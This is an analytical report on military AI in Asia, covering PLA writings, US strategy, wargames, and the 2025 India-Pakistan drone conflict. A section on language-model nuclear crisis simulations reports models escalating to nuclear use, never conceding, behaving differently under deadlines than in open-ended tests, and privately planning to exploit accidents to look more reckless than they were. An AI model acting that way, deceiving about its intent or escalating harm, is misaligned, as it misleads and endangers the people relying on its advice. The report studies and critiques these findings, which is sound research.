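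The PLA also has doubts about its officers. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for those who struggle with tasks such as judging a situation or understanding what their superiors want. According to some articles in the RAND study, AI could worsen the problem by creating an "information cocoon", in which officers stop looking for explanations that the software has not offered. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that China's leaders may have another domestic motive for wanting AI in command if corruption persists among senior officers, because they doubt those officers' loyalty. The Pentagon could not remove that motive by disclosing information about its own AI.

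One of these worries conflicts with the uncertainty claim, because it makes ignorance of what a rival can do a reason for caution. The experts whose writing Bresnick reviewed argue that an army can't know whether an enemy has already broken into its networks, so it has less reason to trust the AI that runs on them. This doesn't seem to have persuaded them to hold back. Most thought that new military technologies such as AI could encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms racing, but they still appeared to favour developing them.

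Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation in the more recent articles. This may reflect a difference in who was sampled rather than a loss of interest within the PLA, since the two studies drew on different writers. Bresnick's sample includes civilian academics, who are more likely to write about strategic stability than engineers working on target recognition. Censorship may also have played a part. Bresnick warned that tighter political control could lead authors to avoid some views and could remove whole publications from the record.

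### American claims of a lead

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and ordered that the newest commercial models reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. Hegseth also told officials that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't do quite what its users intend. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, this would count as choosing a lower level of safety.

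The strategy refers to "adversaries" without naming China, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* similarly promises an advantage over "near-peer adversaries". Hegseth writes that the pace of commercial innovation in America's own private sector is fuelling the race. He also writes that the United States must build on its existing lead, and that it has data from two decades of operations that no other military can replicate. The experts Bresnick cites would probably agree with his claim about the data.

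The strategy therefore supports the response claim in general terms but barely supports the uncertainty claim, since Hegseth does not argue that the United States must hurry because it can't tell what China has. The strategy's classified annex may be more specific.

Other American statements are less confident. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has stressed that the department historically deployed too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano. In August 2026 he warned that China could overtake the United States in the technology race, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (*Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне*, 2026). Michael and Hegseth could both be right, because a country that leads now can still fall behind. Both messages are also useful to a department asking for money, because a lead suggests that past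 spending worked and a threat to that lead is a reason to spend more.

The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, which Congress received in December 2025, is more careful than many summaries of it, and the passages quoted below do not establish what Chinese units can do with AI. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes the report's finding that China "narrowed the performance gap" in large language models in 2024, but that finding concerned commercial and academic models. The report adds only that China's policy of sharing civilian technology with the military gives the PLA "an opportunity to incorporate" recent advances. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes another passage, which describes what China "believes" about the next revolution in warfare.

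Some of China's progress may come from American technology. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded, in a joint report with the House's China committee, that much of this progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI and Anthropic models for defence work. If this is common, a better American model may soon improve Chinese military software too, which weakens the argument that the United States can stay ahead by moving faster.

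### A workshop in Beijing

Experts from several of these countries compared their fears at a two-day workshop that SIPRI and a Chinese research institute held in Beijing in September 2018. The volume Saalman edited from the workshop has 13 contributors: five from China, three from South Korea, two each from Japan and Russia, and Saalman, from the United States. Indian and Pakistani experts also attended, but there is no mention of any North Koreans.

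The Chinese and Russian contributors were especially afraid of a "false negative", in which a warning system misses a real attack. Li Xiang, an engineer at a Chinese shipbuilding institute, thought American AI might learn the routes and launch sites of China's mobile missiles. Another Chinese participant feared that American advances could turn China's second strike into a "third strike", because the United States might attack twice before China could respond, and concluded that China would have to take countermeasures in advance. A government with these fears might tolerate more false alarms to miss fewer attacks.

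American and Russian participants warned that officers who relied too heavily on automated systems might act rashly, though they thought faster analysis could give people more time to check the facts. A Japanese expert considered the danger less immediate, since armies still used machine learning mostly for observation, and it played little part in decisions. Arie Koichi, a lieutenant colonel in Japan's army, worried that AI could undermine the American promise to protect Japan and South Korea with nuclear weapons.

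Saalman's own chapters complicate the response claim. She found that China had traditionally developed its weapons in response to American forces and policies. By 2019, however, Chinese engineers were developing their own models and strategic reasoning, some of it closer to Russia's, whereas a decade earlier Chinese publications on AI had only described foreign systems and ways to counter them. The volume also concludes that states which see themselves as weaker may accept the risks of machine learning to avoid being caught off guard. This conclusion is among the clearest expert support for the uncertainty claim, but it is a judgement about how states might behave and isn't based on a record of their decisions.

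Since then, language models have become available for armies to experiment with. China has also built many more missiles and is developing an early-warning system, so its leaders should worry less about missing an attack, provided they trust the new system.

Concern about American AI persists, however. Jiang Tianjiao, one of the five Chinese contributors, warned in 2019 that autonomous platforms could increase the risk of an accidental launch, and co-wrote the 2025 article on the spread of American AI to nuclear weapons. In a later brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a regional group of experts and former officials, Jiang urged China and the United States to cooperate.

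### Elsewhere in Asia

Japan's defence ministry published its first policy on the use of AI in July 2024 and presented the technology partly as a way to cope with an ageing and shrinking population. South Korean writers focus more on the threat from North Korea. In APLN's *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks*, a series of expert briefs, Suon Choi argues that South Korea's rapid adoption of AI is transforming the strategic situation on the peninsula and is likely to improve deterrence.

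South Korean experts have had very little evidence about North Korean AI. The known projects described in Saalman's volume included a program that plays the board game Go, a speech-recognition system, and software that identifies faces and fingerprints. Hwang Ji-Hwan, a political scientist in Seoul, acknowledged that outsiders could not tell what military purpose this research had. He nevertheless inferred from both Koreas' skill in cyber operations that military uses were coming. Kim Jong Un's inspections of AI drones in 2025 suggest that he was right.

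An Indian and a Pakistani think tank interpret China's white paper on arms control differently. *China's White Paper on Arms Control in the New Era*, from CENJOWS, a think tank linked to India's armed forces, treats the document as a strategic shift that shows China's ambition to influence global security rules. The Pakistani institute ISSI presents it against a background of growing militarisation and arms racing, which makes China look more like a country reacting to a dangerous world. Some of the difference is probably because Pakistan is China's partner and India is its rival.

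Southeast Asian governments are interested in military AI but say little about any particular enemy. The Philippines and Indonesia have signalled that they want autonomous weapons, and Singapore showed a decision-support system at an exercise in 2024. Miguel Alberto Gomez, writing in the Centre on Asia and Globalisation's *ASEAN Bulletin Issue 5* (2025), attributes this interest to an uncertain strategic environment and the lessons of the war in Ukraine.

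Gomez thinks uncertainty could lead these governments either to trust military AI too much or to distrust it. Leaders who are nervous about the region and know little about the technology may put too much faith in it. But armed forces that buy AI from several foreign suppliers, without knowing how each system was designed, may come to distrust and abandon the systems. He warns against a "race to the bottom" in which states give up caution.

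Smaller states also worry about what the larger ones will do. RSIS's *AI and Regional Security Workshop* (2026) reports that Benjamin Ho, a scholar based in Singapore, saw little political will in Washington or Beijing to address the risks of AI. In September 2026, about 2,000 officers, diplomats and academics from 100 countries met at the Xiangshan Forum, China's main defence conference. Chu (2026), in *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference*, reports that Thailand's defence minister, Adul Boonthumjaroen, told them the most pressing question was how to build an international order, not "who will be the most powerful". Delegates from Malaysia, Laos and Bangladesh were also concerned about AI. Pakistan's defence secretary, Muhammad Ali, said that new technology was "compressing the strategic timeline".

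None of the delegates Chu quotes blamed a particular country, which is unsurprising given that they were guests of the Chinese military. Their remarks are better evidence of a shared fear than of what their governments will buy.

APLN also surveyed its members, who rated cyberattacks on nuclear command systems as the greatest emerging threat. Members of a network concerned with nuclear risk are not a representative sample of Asian defence officials, but their answer is consistent with the fear of hidden intrusions in the Chinese articles Bresnick reviewed.

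### Reading plans as weapons

Military writers often describe what they hope to have as though it already existed. Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District has written that intelligent combat systems can "see, understand, learn, and think" and make "instant kills" possible. Henan is an inland province, and provincial military districts mainly handle recruitment and reserves. Zeng is promoting an idea more than describing weapons China has, but a foreign reader could miss the difference. Wang and colleagues caution that even the academic articles may not reflect what PLA units do.

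News reports can blur the difference between seeking a technology and using it. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises the House committees' findings and opens by saying that China's military is "actively using" Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The procurement records it mentions later are weaker evidence, because they show only that the military "sought" servers able to run those models for a command system. The House report also found that people linked to a Chinese military cyber unit had repeatedly visited the offices of Zhipu, a Beijing AI company. The visits may indicate a direct channel between the unit and the company, but nobody has disclosed what the visitors discussed.

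Chinese analysts make similar inferences about the United States. Several whose work Bresnick reviewed cited publicly reported American tests as evidence that the United States was pulling ahead. But armed forces have more reason to publicise a successful test than a failed one, and announced programmes can fall short of their goals, as Replicator did.

Such readings can influence what a country builds. In an example Saalman gives from outside AI, American officials believed that Russia planned to use nuclear weapons early in a war to force its enemies to back down. Analysts dispute whether Russia had such a plan, but the belief seems to have contributed to the 2018 American decision to seek new low-yield nuclear weapons.

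A planner can reasonably prepare for weapons that may never exist. Suppose Chinese journals propose 100 AI systems. One in five becomes a prototype, and one in four prototypes enters service, so the PLA ends up with five. An American planner doesn't know which five. Suppose also that the loss from meeting a working system unprepared is 30 times the expense of preparing for it. Each proposal has a 5% chance of becoming a real system, so the average loss from ignoring one is 1.5 times the expense of preparing, and it makes sense to prepare for all 100. Chinese analysts would then see the United States preparing against 95 systems that China never fielded, and might wonder why.

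Better information could lead a planner to prepare more or less. If American intelligence identified the 20 prototypes, the planner could ignore the other 80 proposals. But if being unprepared caused a loss of only 10, ignoring a proposal of unknown status would cause an average loss of 0.5, and the planner would at first prepare for none. Learning which 20 had become prototypes would raise the chance for each to 25% and the average loss from ignoring it to 2.5, so the planner would prepare for all 20. Worst-case planning therefore supports the uncertainty claim only where surprise would be very damaging, as with a system that threatened a second-strike force.

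Texts, despite their faults, can help explain what weapons counts leave open. After the Pentagon reported a slowdown in China's production of nuclear warheads, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that Beijing might feel less threatened by the United States than it had in about 2021. He also suggested that China might be giving priority to reform after a corruption scandal in its missile force. The warhead count fits both explanations. To choose between them, an analyst needs evidence of what Chinese leaders thought the United States might do, and most of the public evidence is in speeches, official papers and military journals.

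## Wargames and experiments

When official documents leave a government's motives unclear, researchers can give several groups of people the same crisis, change one fact between groups and compare their decisions. In a survey experiment, each person reads a short scenario and answers alone, while players in a wargame act as leaders or officers and agree on a plan together. Participants' decisions don't put their countries at risk, so the results are better evidence of how a fact changes decisions than of how often real leaders would go to war.

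### Copying a rival

Horowitz's *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) tested the response claim in a survey of Americans, who were more willing to support developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Support also rose when the weapons would protect American troops, which is a reason to adopt them even without a rival. But the public doesn't decide which weapons to develop, and a survey question leaves out the budget limits, testing and sceptical officers that slow real programmes.

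In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

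The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, but might then lose everything. The chance of losing everything was a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. A player who lost the race faced no such risk.

Before running the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk of losing everything was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a separate test of each person's appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The rules may help explain why the maximum mattered so little. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who never take a risk tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright. Even with a maximum of 90%, one Unsafe choice in nine brings only a 10% chance of losing everything, so that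 player would earn about 99 points on average, by this report's calculation.

In analyses they had not planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had almost twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. But this result was barely statistically significant after adjusting for each player's opening move (p = 0.048), and not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way.

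The experiment therefore supports the response claim better than it supports the idea, from models of technology races, that laggards are reckless. It does not test the uncertainty claim, because each player could see the rival's last move, total progress and accumulated risk. The rules also correspond to extreme decisiveness, since a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. Of the 338 participants in the analysis, 44% were South African and 11% Polish. They played as companies whose failures hurt nobody else, whereas a defence ministry would have more time to think and be accountable to more people.

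### Secret access to a rival's nuclear command

A state whose AI system could find all of a rival's missile launchers might believe it could stop the rival from retaliating. Nobody has run a large wargame on exactly that situation, but *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied a similar one, in which players might have secret access to the enemy's nuclear command network that would probably let them prevent a launch.

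The game had 580 players, about 71% of them American, in 115 teams. They included officers, officials, academics and people from industry, and 16% said they had nuclear expertise. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with a neighbour of equal strength. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

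Random assignment determined which teams had access to the enemy's network and which learned that the enemy had access to theirs. The table shows what the teams did.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used its access, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the enemy's network | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Access, and a weakness in its own network | 38% | 92% | 11% |
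| A weakness only | 28% | none given | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | none given | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, only teams with access did.

On the teams with only a weakness, 60% of players in the first crisis and 48% in the second thought the weakness had made them more restrained. Some doubted that their missiles would launch at all. This is evidence against the simplest version of the stability claim, in which a vulnerable state shoots first because it fears losing its weapons.

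The teams with access were bolder. Across all teams, 43 planned counterforce attacks in the second crisis, and 39 of these plans included a cyberattack on the enemy's nuclear command. Nineteen combined the cyberattack with other means, such as air strikes. Many players thought hacking was less provocative than bombing because the enemy might not notice it or know who was responsible. But an enemy that suddenly lost contact with its missiles might find that as provocative as bombing.

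Schneider and colleagues attribute this boldness to overconfidence. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the briefing had told these teams that their access had a high probability of success. The teams without access provide better evidence of overconfidence. Just over 30% of them included a cyberattack on the enemy's nuclear command in their second plan, although nothing in their briefing suggested they could carry one out. This fits Horowitz's view that a new technology is most dangerous while people expect too much of it.

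Fear did affect how teams controlled their weapons. Many teams with a weakness gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, or turned to automatic systems that would retaliate if leaders lost contact. One team told its commanders to launch nuclear weapons in response to a successful attack on its command network, even if no nuclear weapon had landed, so a hacker who wanted only to delay an order could have started a nuclear war.

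Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the uncertainty claim. The teams didn't know where the weakness was or how long it would last, and some responded by adopting automation they might otherwise have avoided. But every team with a weakness received the same vague description, so the game only compared having a weakness with not having one. It can't show whether a precise description would have made teams more careful.

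The game has other limits. Teams had no live opponent and never saw the results of their plans. The two states in the scenario were equally strong and had no allies, which makes them more like the United States and the Soviet Union than North and South Korea. Schneider and colleagues made the cyber weapon stronger than a real one would probably be, so that a finding of no effect would be convincing. The 115 teams were divided into four groups, so the 21% that used nuclear weapons were probably only about six teams.

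### When the loss is a machine

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) asked 28 Americans with military experience to respond to a fictional enemy shooting down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone. Three lost a similar plane, and all four people on board died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for a senior commander.

All three teams that had lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. Seven games is a very small sample, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes anyway, the chance that those three were the ones that had lost a crew would be 1 in 35.

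The players' discussions help explain the difference. Players on the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." To discourage further attacks, these teams proposed steps such as fighter escorts or a diplomatic protest. Teams that had lost a crew talked about recovering the bodies and about looking weak if they did nothing, but even they chose targets that would limit enemy casualties.

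A survey experiment with 158 American officers gave the same result. On average, the officers chose a milder response to losing a drone than to losing a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had been rescued, so deaths can't account for the whole difference.

Drones could still make war more likely if they caused many more incidents. Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make conflicts more frequent but each one less likely to escalate. In another wargame, he found that this lower risk of escalation can also make leaders more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. If drones tripled the number of incidents, the overall danger would fall only if each incident became less than a third as likely to escalate. No experiment has measured both effects together.

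Lin-Greenberg also expects countries to run out of patience after repeated drone losses, sooner if their fleets are small. Australia might therefore take the loss of a Ghost Bat much more seriously than Taiwan would take the loss of a quadcopter.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame set in Northeast Asia in which players' forces could act on their own. Players signaled their commitment to the fight by giving their machines more autonomy. The machines' speed then led to unintended escalation. By contrast, the Predator had a remote pilot, and people had time to decide how to respond.

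The two games are compatible. A drone's loss can have a calming effect if people decide on the response, but the effect may disappear if another machine has already fired back. In a Japanese analysis of the RAND game, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation points out that deterrence would then have to work between people and machines, and between machines. RAND's researchers expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

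People often think of RAND's game as evidence for "flash wars", a fear that CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes alongside the risk of accidental escalation at machine speed. But the game was exploratory and had no comparison games in which people controlled every weapon, so it can show how such a war might start but not how likely one is. RAND also found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, so a government that replaced its crews to save lives might make an attack more tempting.

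Two American research centres, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, ran a tabletop game about encounters between uncrewed craft and Chinese forces. According to Breaking Defense, the players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own drones even if China refused to do the same or broke a promise to. This is expert judgement, and the game did not test whether the rules would work. It is plausible, however, because a drone programmed to keep its distance is less likely to cause a collision whatever the other side does.

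### Trust in machines and automated threats

Officers who use decision-support systems have to know when to ignore them. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this problem with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Japan and South Korea. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from a person or an AI system and could change their answer.

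People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make an officer more likely to over-rely on AI than no training would. This would be a particular concern for the PLA, which has doubts about its own officers.

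Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at a single point in time, so their results don't prove that the same person moves from distrust to overconfidence and then to good judgement. Their participants were also ordinary adults identifying aircraft on a screen, whereas radar crews have more training but also more reason to panic.

Leaders might want an automated system because they can't overrule it. An enemy may doubt that a president would carry out a threat to use nuclear weapons. The threat may be easier to believe if a machine will launch them under set conditions. For this reason, some teams in Schneider and colleagues' game planned to tell the enemy about their automatic retaliation.

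Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in *Out of the Loop Again* with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Their scenario involved a Russian invasion of Estonia and a nuclear threat. Participants tended to find the threat more credible, and to be more willing to back down, when an automated system would carry it out. If leaders come to believe this, they have a reason to automate besides speed or accuracy.

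People who read a scenario accept that the launch system is automated because they are told so. A real government would have to judge whether its rival had given up control, and the rival would struggle to prove that it had. North Korea, for example, could announce an automatic launch system that didn't exist. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much a state would gain from an automated threat in practice. If the state did build such a system, it would also risk a launch caused by a false alarm.

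### Nuclear crises between language models

Researchers have also replaced human players with language models, partly because a model can play for hundreds of turns and explain each move in writing. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) reports the most detailed of these simulations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

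In each turn, both models simultaneously assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had a deadline set by the scenario.

The table gives each model's wins and losses against the other two. The last three columns show how often each model reached each level of violence in its 14 appearances, with its game against itself counted as two appearances.

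| Model | No deadline | Deadline | Used nuclear weapons | Threatened or began a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that sometimes replaced a model's action with a more violent one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position.

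The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It was usually restrained and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but it used nuclear weapons in every game that had one. In one game, after GPT-5.2 had repeatedly held back, Gemini predicted on the last turn that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war. An army that tested this model only in open-ended exercises would have badly misjudged how likely it was to use nuclear weapons.

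Threats rarely worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included signals and threats. Credible threats did not always prevent nuclear use either. Two copies of Claude that rated each other as credible reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended their game on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as credible, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals.

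Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and only the model affected was told that its action had been unintended. In their private reasoning, models sometimes planned to benefit from looking reckless instead of correcting the impression. Gemini, for example, planned to use an accident to seem more willing to take risks than it was.

The game's rules probably account for some of this violence. The side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain ended the game. A model that kept holding back against an aggressive opponent was therefore likely to lose. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again.

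Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same instructions, so the instructions can't have determined the results. This is a good defence of his findings about the differences between models, but the instructions could still explain the high level of nuclear use they had in common. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for much statistical confidence, and that the effect of deadlines is hard to isolate because they were tied to particular scenarios.

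The 95% is not directly comparable with the 9% of Schneider and colleagues' human teams that used nuclear weapons in the second crisis. Those teams wrote a single plan for each crisis and gained no points for escalating, while the models had many turns in which they could use nuclear weapons. A fair comparison would put people and models through the same game. Payne cites an earlier study that did this with a crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded. He also cites Rivera and colleagues, who found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts.

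### Why a model is not a state

Later in 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven models play Fernández Domingos and Han's race under the same rules as people and compared the results with the human data (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' averages ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

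A model could choose Unsafe about as often as people did without playing like them. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, but about half of its games fitted none of the 11 common patterns that Pham and colleagues identified. Human players showed all 11 patterns, while Claude Opus 5's games all fell into two. A simulation in which one model plays every government would therefore leave out much of the variety that makes real rivals hard to predict.

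Small changes in the instructions could also determine whether a model's behavior fit the theory that players who are behind take more risks. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano normally took more risks when it was last (33% Unsafe) than when it was leading (20%), as people tend to do. When a sentence in the instructions described the company's leader as fond of risk, the order reversed, to 50% when last and 63% when leading.

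A model may also make sensible-looking moves without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but researchers have to check that a model can track the game before they treat its moves as strategy.

States differ from models in more basic ways. A government's decision usually passes through several people who can object. One player in Schneider and colleagues' game reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal". Payne's models had no colleagues to overrule them, no voters and no families in the target cities. Their training text also included Cold War strategy, so a model that gives lost credibility as a reason not to back down may be repeating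 a theory from that text. Its output is therefore weak evidence that the theory is true of leaders.

The simulations are much more useful as tests of AI advisers. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but armed forces already use AI for analysis and decision support. Suppose an officer in a crisis over Taiwan asks such a system for five options. If the system behaves like Payne's models, it may not include a concession in any of them, and a tired staff may not think to add one. Its advice might also become more aggressive if the officer mentions a deadline.

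Two rivals using different models could receive different kinds of bad advice. One side's system might consistently predict restraint while the other's recommended exploiting it. Developers also replace their models every few months, so an army can't assume that the next version will have the same faults. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 are a reason for an army to test the system it uses, with and without deadlines, but they don't predict how that system will behave.

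### Uncertainty, confidence and the missing Asian players

None of these games changed how much players knew about the quality of a rival's AI, so the uncertainty claim has not been tested directly. The closest evidence comes from teams that feared a hidden weakness in their nuclear command. They held back from using nuclear weapons but were more willing to automate them. Uncertainty might therefore speed the adoption of dangerous automated nuclear systems without making a deliberate first strike more attractive.

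The games suggest that confidence is a greater threat to stability than fear. The teams that used nuclear weapons were those that believed they could stop the enemy from firing back. If this carries over to AI, software that seems able to find every launcher would be more dangerous than software that only alarms a rival, and exaggerated claims about such software could do as much harm as a real breakthrough. For drones, the outcome seems to depend on whether people still have time to decide what to do after the first loss.

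Very few of the players came from the Asian countries this report examines. Lin-Greenberg's wargame players and officers were American, and Schwartz and Horowitz's participants were British. Schneider and colleagues ran their game 12 times, but only once in Asia, in Thailand. Horowitz and Kahn included Chinese, Japanese and South Korean adults, but these were members of the public. A Chinese officer who answers to a party committee, or a Pakistani officer who expects missiles within minutes, might respond quite differently from an American at a war college.

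Asian officials and experts have taken part in wargames, including one that the Sasakawa Peace Foundation ran with experienced security practitioners from Japan, Taiwan and the United States. Its scenario opened with power cuts and cyberattacks linked to China that disrupted Taiwan's election in January 2028, and all three teams tried to avoid escalation. That opening concerned cyberattacks and disinformation rather than AI, but similar players could test the claim that uncertainty itself drives adoption. One group would learn that a Chinese drone swarm worked well, another that it worked badly, and a third only that it existed. If the claim is right, the third group should order more autonomous weapons than the average of the other two.

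## Drones and AI in recent crises and wars

Asian leaders have had to respond to rivals' drones with lives and territory at stake, conditions that no wargame can reproduce. But the drones' effect is hard to isolate, because a crisis cannot be rerun without them. The largest case was in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days and used attack drones against each other for the first time.

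### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as terrorist camps. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) uses debris, satellite photographs and the two governments' conflicting claims to reconstruct what followed.

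Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft on the first day, and there is evidence for up to four. Neither side seems to have flown a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace during the conflict. Soldiers exchanged heavy fire in Kashmir, but elsewhere the fighting over the next two nights was mostly between drones and air defences.

The table follows the Stimson Center's account, except for the number of places Pakistan attacked, which comes from the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*. Pakistan denied making any drone attacks before the last night of the conflict.

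| Period | Pakistani attacks on India | Indian attacks on Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Early on 7 May | None (Pakistan fired at Indian aircraft) | Missiles, artillery and drones against nine sites |
| Night of 7–8 May and next morning | Drones against 15 places | Drones against air defences (Pakistan reported 11 sites) |
| Night of 8–9 May | Drones, and by some accounts missiles, against 36 places | Drones against four air-defence sites |
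| Night of 9–10 May | Drones and ballistic missiles against 26 air bases | Missiles and drones against at least 11 military sites |

Pakistan's own figure for the last night was 15 air bases, not 26.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the drones used in the India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025. Officials on both sides spoke of hundreds over four nights, according to Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (2025). An officer in India's border force later said India had foiled 413 Pakistani drone attacks. Pakistan claimed to have shot down 48 Indian drones between the evening of 8 May and midday on 9 May. The BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* contrasts the scale of drone use with that in Ukraine, where both armies use thousands.

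Most of Pakistan's drones seem to have been cheap and basic. They cluttered Indian radar screens and drew fire, while a smaller number of surveillance and attack drones flew among them. On the last night Pakistan added the Turkish Yiha-III, which flies into its target but carries a warhead at most about a tenth the size of those on India's cruise missiles. India used Israeli Harpy and Harop drones, which can circle an area and then dive on a radar. It also flew British Banshee target drones, probably as decoys.

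The drones did little visible damage. India acknowledged limited damage at four places, and satellite photographs show no clear sign of more. Pakistan said one Indian drone attack injured four soldiers and damaged some equipment. Gunfire and shelling near the line dividing Kashmir, by contrast, killed more than 50 people.

India and Pakistan both still claim to have won. India's Press Information Bureau says that the Indian air force jammed Pakistan's Chinese-supplied air defences and finished its mission in 23 minutes. Ahmad (2026), in an article for a Pakistani think tank, says that India lost seven fighters at the start and had to pull its air force back to rear bases.

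### What AI contributed

The most detailed claims about AI come from Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian army's information systems during the fighting and briefed journalists in October 2025. According to ThePrint, he said AI shortened the army's "kill chain" and supplied exact coordinates for strikes, with a "human in the loop". Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) describes about 23 applications that together gave commanders a shared picture of the battle. They included decision-support systems such as small language models that sorted intelligence, reviews of the previous three hours, and heat maps showing where to send resources.

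The army also claimed 94% accuracy in targeting Pakistani assets, according to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*. That figure means little without a definition of accuracy. It could mean that 94% of the targets the software proposed were real and 6% were not. It could also mean that the software found 94% of the Pakistani equipment in an area, in which case it may also have flagged many false targets, such as farm vehicles. The army has an interest in presenting its software as a success.

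Most of the drones on both sides probably had a remote pilot or followed a preset route. The clearest exception is the Harpy, which finds and attacks a radar by itself after launch. It fits the definition of an autonomous weapon but doesn't need modern AI, because it follows the radar's own signal. Crews can defend themselves by switching off their radars, and the Stimson Center suggests that some Pakistani crews may have transmitted less for this reason. Switching off a radar helps the attacker even if no drone hits anything, because the crew can no longer use it to detect incoming aircraft.

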